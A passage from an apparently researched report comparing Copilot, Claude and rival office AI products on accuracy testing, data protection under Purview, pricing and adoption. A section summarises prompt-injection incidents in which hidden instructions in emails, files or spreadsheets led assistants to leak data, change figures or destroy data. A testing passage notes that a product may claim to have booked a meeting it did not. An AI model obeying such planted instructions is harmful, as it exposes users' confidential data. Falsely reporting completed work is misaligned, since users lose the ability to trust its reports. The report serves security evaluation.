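Comparing the two Copilot setups would show how much the model matters, and comparing Copilot on Claude with Anthropic's add-in would show how much the product matters. Automatic model selection would need a separate run because Copilot might change models between tasks.

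Each task should also come in two versions, one with the right file attached and one where the product has to find it. If Claude did much worse only when it had to search, the problem would be grounding. If it did worse even with the file attached, Andreou's claim about accuracy would have much better support.

Scorers should see only the finished files and not know which product made them. They should check facts and formulas against answers agreed in advance, and treat a wrong total as more serious than a poor choice of font. For Outlook, they would need to check the calendar and the sent mail, because a product can report that it has booked a meeting when it hasn't.

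Testers should time each task from when the user sends the request until the file is good enough to use, including any time a person spends correcting it. They should count unfinished tasks as failures, because otherwise Copilot's average would leave out its ten-minute freeze in Farre's test. They should also record how much reasoning each model was set to do. When Poeltl and colleagues changed that setting for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, its average score rose from 86.9 at the lowest level to 90.1 at the highest, so a tester could make Claude look faster or more accurate by changing the setting.

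Finally, the testers should complete all the runs within a few days and publish the dates. Anthropic's and OpenAI's Excel add-ins do not show version numbers, so the date may be the only record of which version the testers used.

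## Whether Copilot protects company data better

Andreou also told sales staff that Claude lacks the security integrations large companies need. These are mostly connections to Purview, Microsoft's software for labelling, tracking and restricting sensitive data. Customers can check this claim more easily than claims about speed or accuracy, because Microsoft and Anthropic both publish technical guidance on how their products handle permissions, labels and logs.

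Purview's sensitivity labels classify files, for example as Highly Confidential. A label can also encrypt the file and limit what each reader may do with it. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy blocks particular actions, such as emailing a labelled file outside the company. Purview also keeps an audit log and helps a company's lawyers find and preserve records.

One example shows the differences. An HR manager keeps a workbook labelled Highly Confidential in SharePoint. It lists planned redundancies, and the manager wants an AI product to add up their cost by department.

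### The workbook in Copilot

The workbook stays in SharePoint, and Copilot can find it only because the manager has permission to open it. Microsoft says in its guidance on Copilot's agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that it does all the searching itself and gives the model only the relevant material. If the model is Claude, that material still goes to Anthropic's servers.

Whether Copilot can use the file's contents depends on how the company has set up the label. If the label encrypts the file, Copilot can use the contents only if the manager has the right to extract them. If it doesn't, the "Highly Confidential" label may not stop Copilot from using them. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check the label's usage rights and whether a DLP rule covers Copilot before telling their legal department that Copilot can't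 read such files.

Administrators can also stop Copilot and some other services from analysing files with a certain label. They have to use PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, because the option isn't in Purview's normal settings, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

DLP rules for Copilot have gaps too. Bertram warns that citations and file titles can still reveal information about a blocked file, and that a rule may not catch a file the user uploads with the prompt. New rules can also be slow to take effect, as Redmond (2026) found in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* when testing a rule to keep Copilot from using external email.

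Copilot Cowork got these protections later than the rest of Copilot. Microsoft's comparison page described it as "fully integrated with Microsoft Purview", but *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) lists the extension of DLP to Cowork among the updates for November 2026. A further control, due in January 2027, is meant to keep sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers even if they are unlabelled, according to *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026).

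Purview records the manager's exchange with Copilot in its audit log, and the company's lawyers can search for it later. Microsoft's contract covers the whole process, including any work by Claude, except for certain preview models.

### The workbook in Claude

The manager could instead ask Claude to find the workbook through the Microsoft 365 connector. The original stays in SharePoint, but a copy of whatever Claude retrieves goes to Anthropic and becomes part of the chat. Anthropic keeps that copy for as long as it stores the chat, although it says the connector itself doesn't cache files.

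The connector uses the manager's own permissions, so Claude shouldn't find anything she couldn't open herself. But ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, by an individual security researcher, argues that Anthropic's promise to keep users out of other people's private files doesn't hold for accounts with privileged roles, such as administrators' accounts.

In April 2026, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* tested how the connector handled restricted material. Claude left out files from a SharePoint site that the tester had closed to Copilot, because the restriction removes them from the search results Claude also uses. The reviewer also explains that Claude can't open a file if its label encrypts it. This keeps an encrypted workbook away from Claude, but it also means that Claude, unlike Copilot, can't help a manager who is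 entitled to ask about it.

Some companies let staff sign in only from the office network. This blocks the connector for everyone unless the company makes an exception, because its requests come from Anthropic's servers. Rules about which devices staff may use work, but Microsoft checks the device the manager last connected from, which may not be the one she is using now. Microsoft 365's audit log records each file the connector opens.

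With Claude for Excel, the manager opens the workbook herself and the add-in reads it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, Anthropic deletes what she sends and receives within 30 days, with some exceptions, and her chat history stays in the browser on her computer. The add-in does not follow any retention period the company has set, and its activity doesn't appear in Claude's Enterprise audit logs. Companies can send records of prompts and documents to their own logging system, but they have to set this up.

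When the manager signs in with a Claude account, Anthropic's contract applies. A company can also run the add-ins through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where Anthropic says it has no access to prompts or answers. But if the add-ins get Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic's data terms apply, even though the customer is using Microsoft's cloud. Claude in Copilot normally comes under Microsoft's terms.

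### Whether Claude enforces Purview policies

Microsoft says Claude "did not enforce Microsoft Purview policies and exposed confidential information" in a demonstration recorded on 29 April 2026. The claim about Purview policies was largely right at the time. Microsoft's guidance from May lists auditing and activity reports as the only Purview functions that worked with Claude Enterprise, which means that labels and data loss prevention did not.

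The word "exposed" is more doubtful, because Microsoft doesn't say who saw the information. If it was only the user, who had permission to open the file, nobody learned anything they weren't allowed to know. The risk would be that the file's contents left Microsoft 365 against the company's rules, or that Claude put them in an unlabelled document that the user could then forward.

Anthropic says its connector's permissions "inherently respect" Microsoft 365's DLP policies, which seems to contradict Microsoft. Both statements could be true if they refer to different policies. If a policy stops the manager from opening a file, it also stops Claude from opening it for her. But a policy that applies only to Copilot has no effect on Claude.

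Anthropic has added several controls since the demonstration:

- **June:** Purview began collecting records of Claude Enterprise activity. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Extends Purview With Visibility and Control of Anthropic Claude*, wrote that this would let companies apply DLP policies to Claude, but Microsoft's guidance listed DLP as unsupported.
- **August:** Anthropic released a beta of inference hooks. Before Claude processes a prompt or a file from a connector, the customer's own security server inspects it and allows or blocks it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, says this covers chat, Claude Code, Cowork and connected tools, but does not mention the Office add-ins.
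- **By October:** Companies could retrieve records of Claude for Excel sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, in beta. In June, Anthropic had said this was not possible.
- **December:** On the 2nd, Anthropic made label blocking generally available to Enterprise customers. An administrator chooses which Purview labels to block, and Claude won't read files or emails with those labels through the connector or the Office add-ins.

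Label blocking directly addresses Microsoft's complaint, and Microsoft's blanket statement that Claude doesn't enforce Purview policies is now out of date. But Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes the control as "best-effort". Label blocking doesn't cover every file or feature, and it is off by default. Some organisations can't use it, including those that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health data.

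Blocking files by label is also less precise than Copilot's controls. If the HR manager's company blocks files labelled Highly Confidential, Claude can't read the redundancy workbook for anyone. Copilot can read an encrypted workbook for the manager while refusing a colleague who has permission to view it but not to extract its contents.

### ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise

Purview could do more with ChatGPT Enterprise than with Claude Enterprise in June 2026, when McDowell, in *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT*, compared them with Copilot:

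| Purview function | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply labels and encryption rights | Yes | No | No |
| Block data with DLP rules | Yes | No | No |
| Detect sensitive data in prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal search and retention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audit log | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For ChatGPT and Claude, Purview collects the records about a day after the conversation. This can help a company investigate a leak, but it can't prevent one. McDowell calls the link "a camera, not a lock". Microsoft also charges extra for the link, based on use.

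Neither ChatGPT nor Claude could open encrypted files. Office 365 for IT Pros noted in February that ChatGPT, unlike Claude, was not blocked by the SharePoint restriction that keeps Copilot out of a whole site, because OpenAI's connector uploaded the files for processing.

There is less evidence about Gemini Enterprise. Microsoft's guidance on AI websites, which covers Google Gemini in general, lists DLP as supported and sensitivity labels as unsupported. That partly supports Microsoft's claim that Gemini Enterprise didn't enforce Purview protections, but it doesn't show what Google's own controls can do.

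Purview can also stop staff from pasting or uploading sensitive data to AI websites, including ChatGPT and Claude, on computers the company manages. It checks pasted text for sensitive content such as card numbers, but doesn't check the label on the original file. These checks wouldn't catch a file that Claude fetches through its connector, because the file never passes through the employee's browser.

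### Anthropic as a subprocessor and the EU Data Boundary

Anthropic has been Microsoft's subprocessor for Copilot since January 2026, so customers can hold Microsoft responsible if something goes wrong with Claude in Copilot. Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output also covers Claude.

The exception is what Microsoft calls "Preview models with Data Retention". For these models, Anthropic is an independent processor and its own terms apply, according to a June copy of Microsoft's guidance. The models are off by default everywhere, so a customer has to turn them on.

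When Claude Fable 5 was released in June, Anthropic kept prompts for 30 days and flagged ones for up to two years, according to Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that uses customer-controlled cloud storage to hold the data needed to detect misuse. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention.

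However, Microsoft's contract doesn't keep the data in Europe. Under its EU Data Boundary, Microsoft commits to storing and processing customers' data within the EU and EFTA countries (Microsoft, 2025), but this commitment doesn't cover Claude in Copilot. Microsoft still stated this exception on its Claude comparison page in October 2026, and there is no sign that it has ended since. Berry thought in June that Microsoft would probably bring Claude to its European data centres eventually, but found no date for this.

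European customers also can't assume that Claude is off. Microsoft leaves its general setting for Anthropic's models off by default in the EU and EFTA countries, but a separate setting controls Claude in Excel, PowerPoint and Word. That setting is on by default for organisations that joined Microsoft 365 after 25 March 2026. Some older customers got the same default, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. If they left it on, Claude could process their Excel and PowerPoint work outside the boundary from 4 May.

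This doesn't necessarily break EU law, which allows companies to send personal data abroad under certain conditions. But a hospital or bank may have promised its patients or customers that their data will stay in Europe. Such an organisation could turn Claude off in Copilot, though it should also check which Copilot services now use OpenAI's infrastructure. Anthropic's add-ins might suit it better than Claude in Copilot, because a company that runs them through Amazon or Google can specify a cloud region. Whether that keeps all the processing in Europe depends on the cloud provider's terms for the model.

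### Security failures in Copilot and its rivals

In January 2026, Microsoft found that Copilot Chat was ignoring sensitivity labels and data loss prevention policies and summarising confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a coding error and began rolling out a fix in early February. Office 365 for IT Pros mentioned the bug that month while reviewing Microsoft's claim that Copilot enforces sensitivity labels.

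Microsoft said the bug had not shown anyone information they weren't already allowed to see. That is a reasonable defence, but Anthropic could say the same about Microsoft's April demonstration if the user there had permission to open the file.

A more dangerous kind of failure is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or email and an AI product follows them. Researchers have found it in all four companies' products:

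- **Copilot:** In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let an attacker extract company data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.
- **ChatGPT:** In September 2025, Radware disclosed a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI had already fixed it.
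- **Gemini Enterprise:** In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw that could have leaked a company's emails, calendar entries and documents. Google fixed it.
- **Claude:** In January 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, PromptArmor showed that a file with hidden instructions could make it send a user's other files to an attacker.

Anthropic found in its own tests that hidden instructions in a spreadsheet could make Claude for Excel leak sensitive information, change important figures or destroy data. The add-in asks users to confirm risky actions, and Anthropic advises them to use it only with trusted spreadsheets. That advice seriously restricts a finance department that gets workbooks from suppliers and clients every day.

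Weak logging makes such incidents harder to investigate. In June 2026, Pluto Security reported a gap in the audit records of Claude's Office add-ins and said users could bypass some of the add-ins' restrictions. The Compliance API records available by October should help with the audit gap, at least for companies that collect them.

These cases don't show which product is safest. Researchers examine widely used products more closely, and a flaw that a company has fixed is weak evidence about the ones nobody has found. The potential harm grows as the products become able to act. Anthropic's connector can now send emails and delete files if administrators allow it. From 9 December, Anthropic plans to switch some of these tools from blocked to "needs approval" at organizations that haven't chosen a setting.

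### Companies with and without Purview

Copilot is the safer choice for a company that already labels its files carefully and has DLP rules. Andreou's criticism of Claude's security integrations was mostly fair in July, and Copilot's integrations are still more complete. But the company should test whether its rules stop Copilot from reading a labelled file, and test Copilot Cowork separately.

The company could still give Claude to a small group, such as its financial analysts. It should turn on label blocking first, encrypt the files that Claude must never read, and collect the add-ins' records from the start. If the analysts' work depends on confidential workbooks, though, these precautions could make Claude much less useful to them.

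A company that uses Microsoft 365 but hasn't set up Purview would gain much less from choosing Copilot. It would still have Microsoft's contract and fewer systems to manage. But with no labels or DLP rules to enforce, the main protection is the employee's own permissions, which Claude's connector also relies on. If someone has left the redundancy workbook in a folder that all staff can open, either product could show it to any employee who asks. Copilot may be more likely to, because it is better at finding relevant files without being told where they are. Fixing those permissions would protect the company more than choosing between the assistants.

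Purview matters even less to a company that keeps its files in Google Workspace or elsewhere. Such a company should compare how well each product works with its existing security software. Claude's inference hooks, for example, work with products from Netskope, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

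## Whether Microsoft's AI costs less

In July, Microsoft's executives told sales staff to stress that the company's own models are cheaper and more efficient. This could mean that Microsoft spends less on each answer, or that customers pay less. A Copilot seat costs the same whichever model it uses, so Microsoft keeps the saving when it moves a request from Claude to a cheaper model. Customers gain directly only where they pay by usage, as they do for Copilot Cowork.

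### What an answer costs Microsoft

Microsoft pays Anthropic when Copilot uses Claude. It pays no fee for OpenAI's models, but they still cost money to run. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* points out that every request to Copilot uses chips, memory, storage and network capacity.

This is probably why Microsoft wants to replace some of OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. According to *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026), MAI-Thinking-1 is a mid-sized model with 35 billion active parameters. Active parameters are the numbers a model calculates with to produce each piece of text, so a model with fewer of them generally needs less computing power. But Microsoft also has to pay to train its own models, so these models save money overall only if they handle enough requests.

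In early July, Microsoft's MAI models handled a very small share of Copilot prompts. Bloomberg reported on 7 July that they were answering tens of thousands of prompts a week in Excel and Outlook that had previously gone to other companies' models. Copilot processes many millions of prompts a week, according to Wheatley. Even if the MAI models were answering almost 100,000 and the total was only 10 million, their share was under 1%. A week later, executives were telling staff to sell Copilot partly on the low cost of these models.

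Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said in June that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and that "our goal is to reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". So far the payments have gone up. In January, PYMNTS relayed a report that Microsoft was on track to spend about $500 million a year on Anthropic's AI for its products. By October it was on track to pay more than $2 billion a year for Copilot, according to Parekh's summary of The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*.

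The number of Copilot users more than doubled over the same period, which explains part of the increase. But payments per user also roughly doubled, probably because Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers in January and then built Copilot Cowork on it.

Microsoft holds these costs down mainly with the model router, which Charles Lamanna's teams built with one of its own language models. For example, if an expensive model costs six cents per request and a cheaper one costs one cent, a router that sends 80 of every 100 requests to the cheaper model cuts the average cost from six cents to two. This price ratio is realistic, as Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, puts mid-tier models at one-sixth the cost of the most advanced ones.

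### Anthropic's share of the Copilot price

Dividing $2 billion by 30 million users gives about $67 per user per year, or $5.60 a month. That is a little under a fifth of Copilot's list price of $30 a month.

This is only a rough guide. Both figures are minimums, and the first is an annual rate for a business that was still growing quickly. The average also hides big differences between users, because some companies have turned Claude off and others rely on it heavily. If a quarter of users made all the Claude requests, Microsoft would pay Anthropic about $22 a month for each of them. Microsoft probably recovers some of that through the extra charges for Copilot Cowork, but many customers pay less than $30 for a seat. The calculation also leaves out data centres, support, development and the cost of running every other model, so it can't show whether Copilot makes a profit.

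It suggests a limit on how much customers could save. If Microsoft replaced Claude with a model that cost it nothing and passed on the whole saving, a $30 seat would still cost about $24.40.

### Seat prices

Copilot is an add-on, so customers pay the $30 on top of a Microsoft 365 subscription. As of June, Copilot included Claude at no extra cost, according to Directions on Microsoft.

Smaller firms pay less. Microsoft priced Copilot Business at $21 when it announced the product in December 2025. It is discounting that to $18 until 31 December 2026 for firms that buy up to 300 seats and pay annually. Until the same date, it is also selling Copilot Business with Business Basic, an entry-level office subscription, for $21, the normal price of Copilot Business alone.

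Anthropic and OpenAI divide their charges differently, as an IT research site explains in Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026):

| | Fixed charge | Charge by use |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | $30 per user per month | Cowork, Code and Autopilot |
| Copilot Business | $21 per user per month, or $18 with the discount | Cowork and some other services |
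| Claude Enterprise | A seat fee, which pays only for access | All use of Claude, Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | A seat fee set by contract | Use of Chat, Work and Codex, under some contracts |

Google launched Gemini Enterprise in October 2025 at the same prices as Copilot, $30 per user per month for large companies and $21 for an edition for smaller ones.

Which product is cheapest depends on how much employees use it. Copilot costs a company the same whether an employee asks it fifty ordinary questions a day or one a week. Under Anthropic's plan, the employee who asks one question a week would cost much less. Copilot's fixed price suits a company whose staff will all use it regularly for emails and documents. A company that expects most of its staff to use AI only occasionally could pay less with Claude, depending on the seat fee it agrees with Anthropic.

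### The $99 bundle and other discounts

In March 2026 Microsoft announced E7, a bundle that costs $99 per user per month. Kahn lists the separate prices of its parts: $60 for E5, Microsoft's premium business suite; $30 for Copilot; $15 for Agent 365; and $12 for Entra Suite, which controls who can sign in to what. These total $117, so the bundle saves $18, or about 15%.

A company saves that much only if it wants all four. At the March prices, other combinations work out like this:

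| What the company would otherwise buy | Separate price | Effect of buying E7 |
|---|---|---|
| E5, Copilot, Agent 365 and Entra Suite | $117 | Saves $18 |
| E5, Copilot and Agent 365 | $105 | Saves $6 |
| E5, Copilot and Entra Suite | $102 | Saves $3 |
| E5 and Copilot | $90 | Costs $9 more |
| E5, Agent 365 and Entra Suite | $87 | Costs $12 more, but adds Copilot |

As the last row shows, a company that already wants the other three products can add Copilot for $12 instead of $30. Anthropic or OpenAI might match Copilot's list price and still look expensive to that customer.

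Microsoft offered further discounts in September. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Figma and Workday were giving new discounts on AI products to clients and consulting partners, who were tired of pricing changes and had become choosier about which tools they bought.

Discounts like these can make Copilot cheaper for a particular customer, but they are poor evidence that Microsoft's AI costs less to produce, because Microsoft can accept a smaller profit to win a sale. The customer's price may also rise when the discount ends.

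### Work that customers pay for by use

In March, Microsoft marketing executive Jared Spataro told Fortune that customers wanted to pay per user. In June, Microsoft began charging for Copilot Cowork by use. According to ARPU, a business newsletter, Satya Nadella later said on an earnings call that all of Microsoft's per-user businesses would become "a per-user and usage business".

Customers pay for this work in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. The number of credits for a task depends on the model, how much company data Copilot retrieves, which tools it uses and how long it runs. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* estimates that building a simple app in Cowork takes 250 to 450 credits, or $2.50 to $4.50, while running an app for a whole business unit takes 3,000 to 5,000 credits a month.

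Companies that pay for a year's credits in advance get a discount, ranging from 5% for 300,000 credits to 20% for 300 million. Unused credits expire at the end of the year, so a company that buys at a 5% discount and uses less than 95% of its credits pays more than it would have by paying as it went.

At Microsoft's Ignite conference on 17 November, Judson Althoff, the company's commercial chief, gave a rough cost for a larger job, preparing a conference talk with Copilot. Copilot researched the topics, wrote an outline, made the slides, set up a spreadsheet for tracking customers and coded a 3D demonstration, and Althoff set up an agent to keep everything current. The work took about two hours of his time and cost roughly $100.

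That may be a bargain for one executive, but *Meter Made* (Shelton, 2026) estimates the cost for a company with 6,000 Copilot seats. At $30 each a month, the seats cost $2.16 million a year. If one employee in ten did a job like Althoff's every week, the credits would cost another $3.12 million. A company on E7 would still have to buy the credits, because E7 includes the Copilot seat but no credits.

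Shelton's example probably overstates the bill for most companies. Few employees need a 3D demonstration every week, and they could do some of the research and drafting in ordinary Copilot, which the seat price covers. Administrators can also set spending limits for each department or person. But a company that budgets only for seats could badly underestimate its bill. When Microsoft moved GitHub Copilot to charging by tokens on 1 June, some users said their monthly bills had jumped from $39 to over $3,000, according to Every's *How Microsoft Is Building for a World of Metered Intelligence*.

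Usage charges can also affect small firms. Microsoft turns on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business seats bought through resellers from 1 December 2026. The default limit is 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month, almost twice the full seat price of $21. Customers pay only for what they use and can change the limit, but a firm with 100 full-price seats could see its monthly bill rise from $2,100 to as much as $6,100 without anyone exceeding the default limit.

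Microsoft says in *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) that Copilot Cowork was on average 30–40% cheaper per prompt than Claude Cowork. Its staff tested 12 prompts of varying difficulty in a total of 125 runs. They calculated Copilot's costs from internal logs and Claude's from Anthropic's public API rates, the prices developers pay for each token. Anthropic bills Enterprise customers at those rates, so this was a reasonable way to estimate what many of them would pay.

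Both products used Claude Opus 4.8, so the test supports Microsoft's claims about its system but not those about its own models. Copilot may have found the right information with fewer tokens, or Microsoft may have set lower prices. Microsoft ran the test itself, used only 12 prompts, and didn't mention in its published method whether the results were equally good. If a prompt costs 35% less in Copilot than in Claude, the saving disappears once Copilot users need a second prompt for more than about half of their tasks, assuming Claude needs only one. The comparison also leaves out what each company charges per seat.

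Cheaper models could reduce what customers pay for Copilot tasks, because the price of each task includes the cost of the model. In June, Microsoft promised a model called Cowork 1 that would handle everyday tasks "at a substantially lower cost". Outside Copilot, cheaper models may also explain part of Unilever's $300 million saving.

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. If the price halves but an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the job costs five times as much. Suleyman said at Ignite that technology and finance chiefs kept telling him their spending on tokens was "going through the roof", and he offered cheaper Microsoft models as the answer. Shelton objects that cheaper models don't reduce the number of tokens used. He cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the cost of running each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as tokens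 get cheaper.

### Whether customers get weaker models for the same price

Customers who pay only for seats face a different risk, that Microsoft could move their work to cheaper models and give them worse answers while still charging $30. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* makes this objection, and Suleyman's remark about eliminating the cost of Anthropic's models lends it some support. According to Wheatley, Microsoft has said publicly that its models are less sophisticated than the leading ones.

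The published results for MAI models are mixed. Wheatley reports that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in blind coding tests. Campus Technology attributes a similar result to a different model, MAI-Code-1, and says Microsoft claimed that it also cost less to run. But The Decoder notes that MAI-Thinking-1 was far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in benchmark results from the same launch, and roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model. These results could all be accurate, since people may like code because it is clear and well organised, while a benchmark usually counts how many problems a model solves.

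These results are weak evidence about editing a spreadsheet or drafting an email, which is the work that Microsoft moved to its own models in July. They are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic has released several better models since Opus 4.6 and Microsoft released more of its own in November.

Microsoft replies that the router keeps quality up by giving each request to a model that can handle it. This is plausible for much office work. Campus Technology argues that smaller models can often deal with email, transcription and summaries without users noticing a difference, which leaves the expensive models for complex reasoning. Martindale puts mid-tier models at 90% of the capability of the most advanced ones. Most people would probably accept that in a summary of a routine meeting, but the missing 10% could matter a great deal in a financial model.

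The router therefore has to identify difficult requests. Suppose a cheap model would fail on 10 of every 100 requests that an expensive one would get right. If the router sends only five of those ten to the expensive model, the other five get a worse answer, and the people who asked may never know that a better model was available. Some requests are hard to judge in advance. "Check this table", for example, could mean correcting a spelling mistake or finding an error in a loan calculation.

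The Decoder also suggests that Microsoft could make MAI models the default and charge extra for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Microsoft has already moved some way in this direction. According to the research site Frontier, Microsoft's guidance to customers now groups "specialized frontier models" with the advanced services that it increasingly charges for by use, while the per-seat price still covers ordinary drafting, analysis and summaries.

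Where Copilot lets customers choose the model, they could run a week's ordinary work with the router choosing, repeat it with Claude or GPT selected, and compare the results. For work covered by the seat licence, the customer pays the same either way, so it has no financial reason to accept a cheaper model that does worse. For work billed by use, a cheaper model that does the job equally well saves both the customer and Microsoft money.

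## What business customers have chosen

Companies bought Copilot seats much faster in the first half of 2026 than before, so Microsoft's idea of a complete system appealed to many of them. But Microsoft's latest published seat count comes from its results for the quarter that ended on 30 June, two weeks before the sales sessions, so it can't show whether the coaching worked.

### Copilot's paid seats

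Microsoft (2026) first disclosed how many paid Copilot seats it had sold, 15 million, on its earnings call of 28 January 2026. The figure includes every seat that a company has bought, whether or not an employee uses it. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, notes that it excludes consumers. It also excludes people who use only Copilot Chat, a more limited assistant that comes with business subscriptions at no extra charge. Microsoft said there were "multiples more" Copilot Chat users.

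Microsoft reported over 20 million paid seats on 29 April (Microsoft, 2026) and over 30 million on 29 July (Microsoft, 2026). It did not update the number in October, but *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put total paid Microsoft 365 business seats at 470 million by then.

| Date of results | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
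| 28 January | 15 million | Over 450 million | 3.3% |
| 29 April | Over 20 million | About 450 million | 4.4% |
| 29 July | Over 30 million | About 450 million | 6.7% |
| 28 October | No new count | 470 million | 6.4%, using July's count |

The October share is lower only because it is based on the old Copilot count and a larger total. If Microsoft added another 10 million Copilot seats between July and September, as it did in the previous quarter, the true share would be about 8.5%. The share among office workers is probably higher still, because Microsoft 365's total includes frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, and few employers would buy them a $30 assistant.

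Parekh wrote in October that Copilot had over 30 million corporate users, but Microsoft had given the same number in July, so it isn't evidence of growth after the sales sessions. When an analyst asked on the October earnings call whether Microsoft had disclosed the Copilot numbers, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the company had not, and that it had talked about revenue and usage instead, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

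One quarter without a published number is weak evidence that growth has slowed. Hood also said that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated. Her figure combined Microsoft 365 Copilot with GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's security product, so it doesn't show how many office seats Microsoft sold.

Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in July that many customers were getting discounts of 20% to 40% off the list price, so some of the growth may be due to cheaper seats.

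### How many people use their seats

In February, the Wall Street Journal cited a Citi Research estimate that only 10% of Copilot seats were in use. Microsoft disputed this and said most paid seats were in use, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*.

In July, Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* cited a higher estimate from an unnamed industry report, which found that only 20% to 30% of paying users opened Copilot in a given week. With 20 million seats, that would be 4 to 6 million people, or about 1% of all Microsoft 365 business seats. Windows Latest also quoted an internal memo in which Jacob Andreou said that Copilot had to "earn the right to exist".

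Microsoft responded on the July earnings call that customers now reached "high usage" within days of getting Copilot, when it used to take months. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. A customer can meet that threshold even if weekly use is low. For example, a company with 1,000 seats might have 100 employees who use Copilot every week and another 710 who open it once a month. Microsoft would count 81% of the users as active that month, but only a little over a quarter would open Copilot in a typical week.

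Microsoft also said that average weekly engagement was on par with Outlook and Teams, but it didn't define engagement. If the term means the share of people who open the app, the claim is hard to reconcile with the industry report, since most office workers open their email every day. Both claims could be true if it means how much people do in the app.

By October, daily users had risen nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year, but Microsoft did not give the starting number. It had also just combined its business and consumer versions of Copilot into one product, so the daily users may not all be paying business customers.

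The 10% estimate looks too low for late 2026, given how fast daily use has grown, but there is no good public evidence that most seat holders use Copilot every week. Microsoft could settle most of the argument by publishing how many paid seats are active each week.

### Claude in Microsoft's internal data

In November, The Information reported that use of Claude inside the Office apps was stalling, according to Microsoft's own data. The data covered Anthropic's features inside Microsoft's apps, such as sorting email. According to *Microsoft-Daten* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German account of the report, Claude was well short of Copilot in Word, Excel and Outlook.

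Microsoft is in a good position to count this because it runs the apps and can see both products in them, whereas a survey would rely on people's memories. But it also collected the data itself, and the report came out about a week after Anthropic's new office tools unsettled Microsoft's investors.

The data leave out much of the office work done with Claude. An analyst can upload a budget to Claude's own app, ask for a forecast and download a finished workbook without opening the add-in. Claude Cowork can also produce documents outside Microsoft's apps. Claude Sheets was only days old, so its users could hardly have affected the figures.

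When an employee picks a Claude model in Copilot to fix a spreadsheet, Microsoft would probably count that as use of Copilot. Use of Anthropic's add-in could therefore be stalling while use of Claude in Excel grows, and Microsoft's payments to Anthropic suggest that something like this has happened.

The stall also has several possible causes. Users may have tried the add-in and preferred Copilot, which would support Andreou. But Copilot is already in the apps, and its more capable Agent Mode has been the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint since April. An employee whose company has paid for Copilot has little reason to ask the IT department for an add-in that does similar things. Claude did better than Copilot in the small public tests in Excel, so convenience is at least as likely an explanation as quality.

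The findings still count against Anthropic's add-ins, because more people would probably have made the extra effort if Claude were clearly better for everyday Office work.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at work

The research firm Recon Analytics asked subscribers to AI chatbots which one they mainly used. The share who named Copilot fell from nearly 19% to 12% in the six months to January 2026, while Gemini's share rose by three percentage points. TechFinitive, which took the figures from the Wall Street Journal, does not report the sample size or who paid for the research.

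Microsoft was selling more Copilot seats during those months. The two trends are compatible because employers usually buy the seats, while employees decide which chatbot to open. Someone with a Copilot licence at work might still pay for ChatGPT and use it more. The survey ended before Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork and made Agent Mode the default, so it can't show what people preferred by the time of the sales sessions.

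In reply to the Journal's report, Microsoft compared the number of customers each company had:

| Product | Business customers in early 2026, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 15 million paid seats |
| Gemini | About 8 million |
| ChatGPT | 7 million seats |
| Claude | 300,000 business customers |

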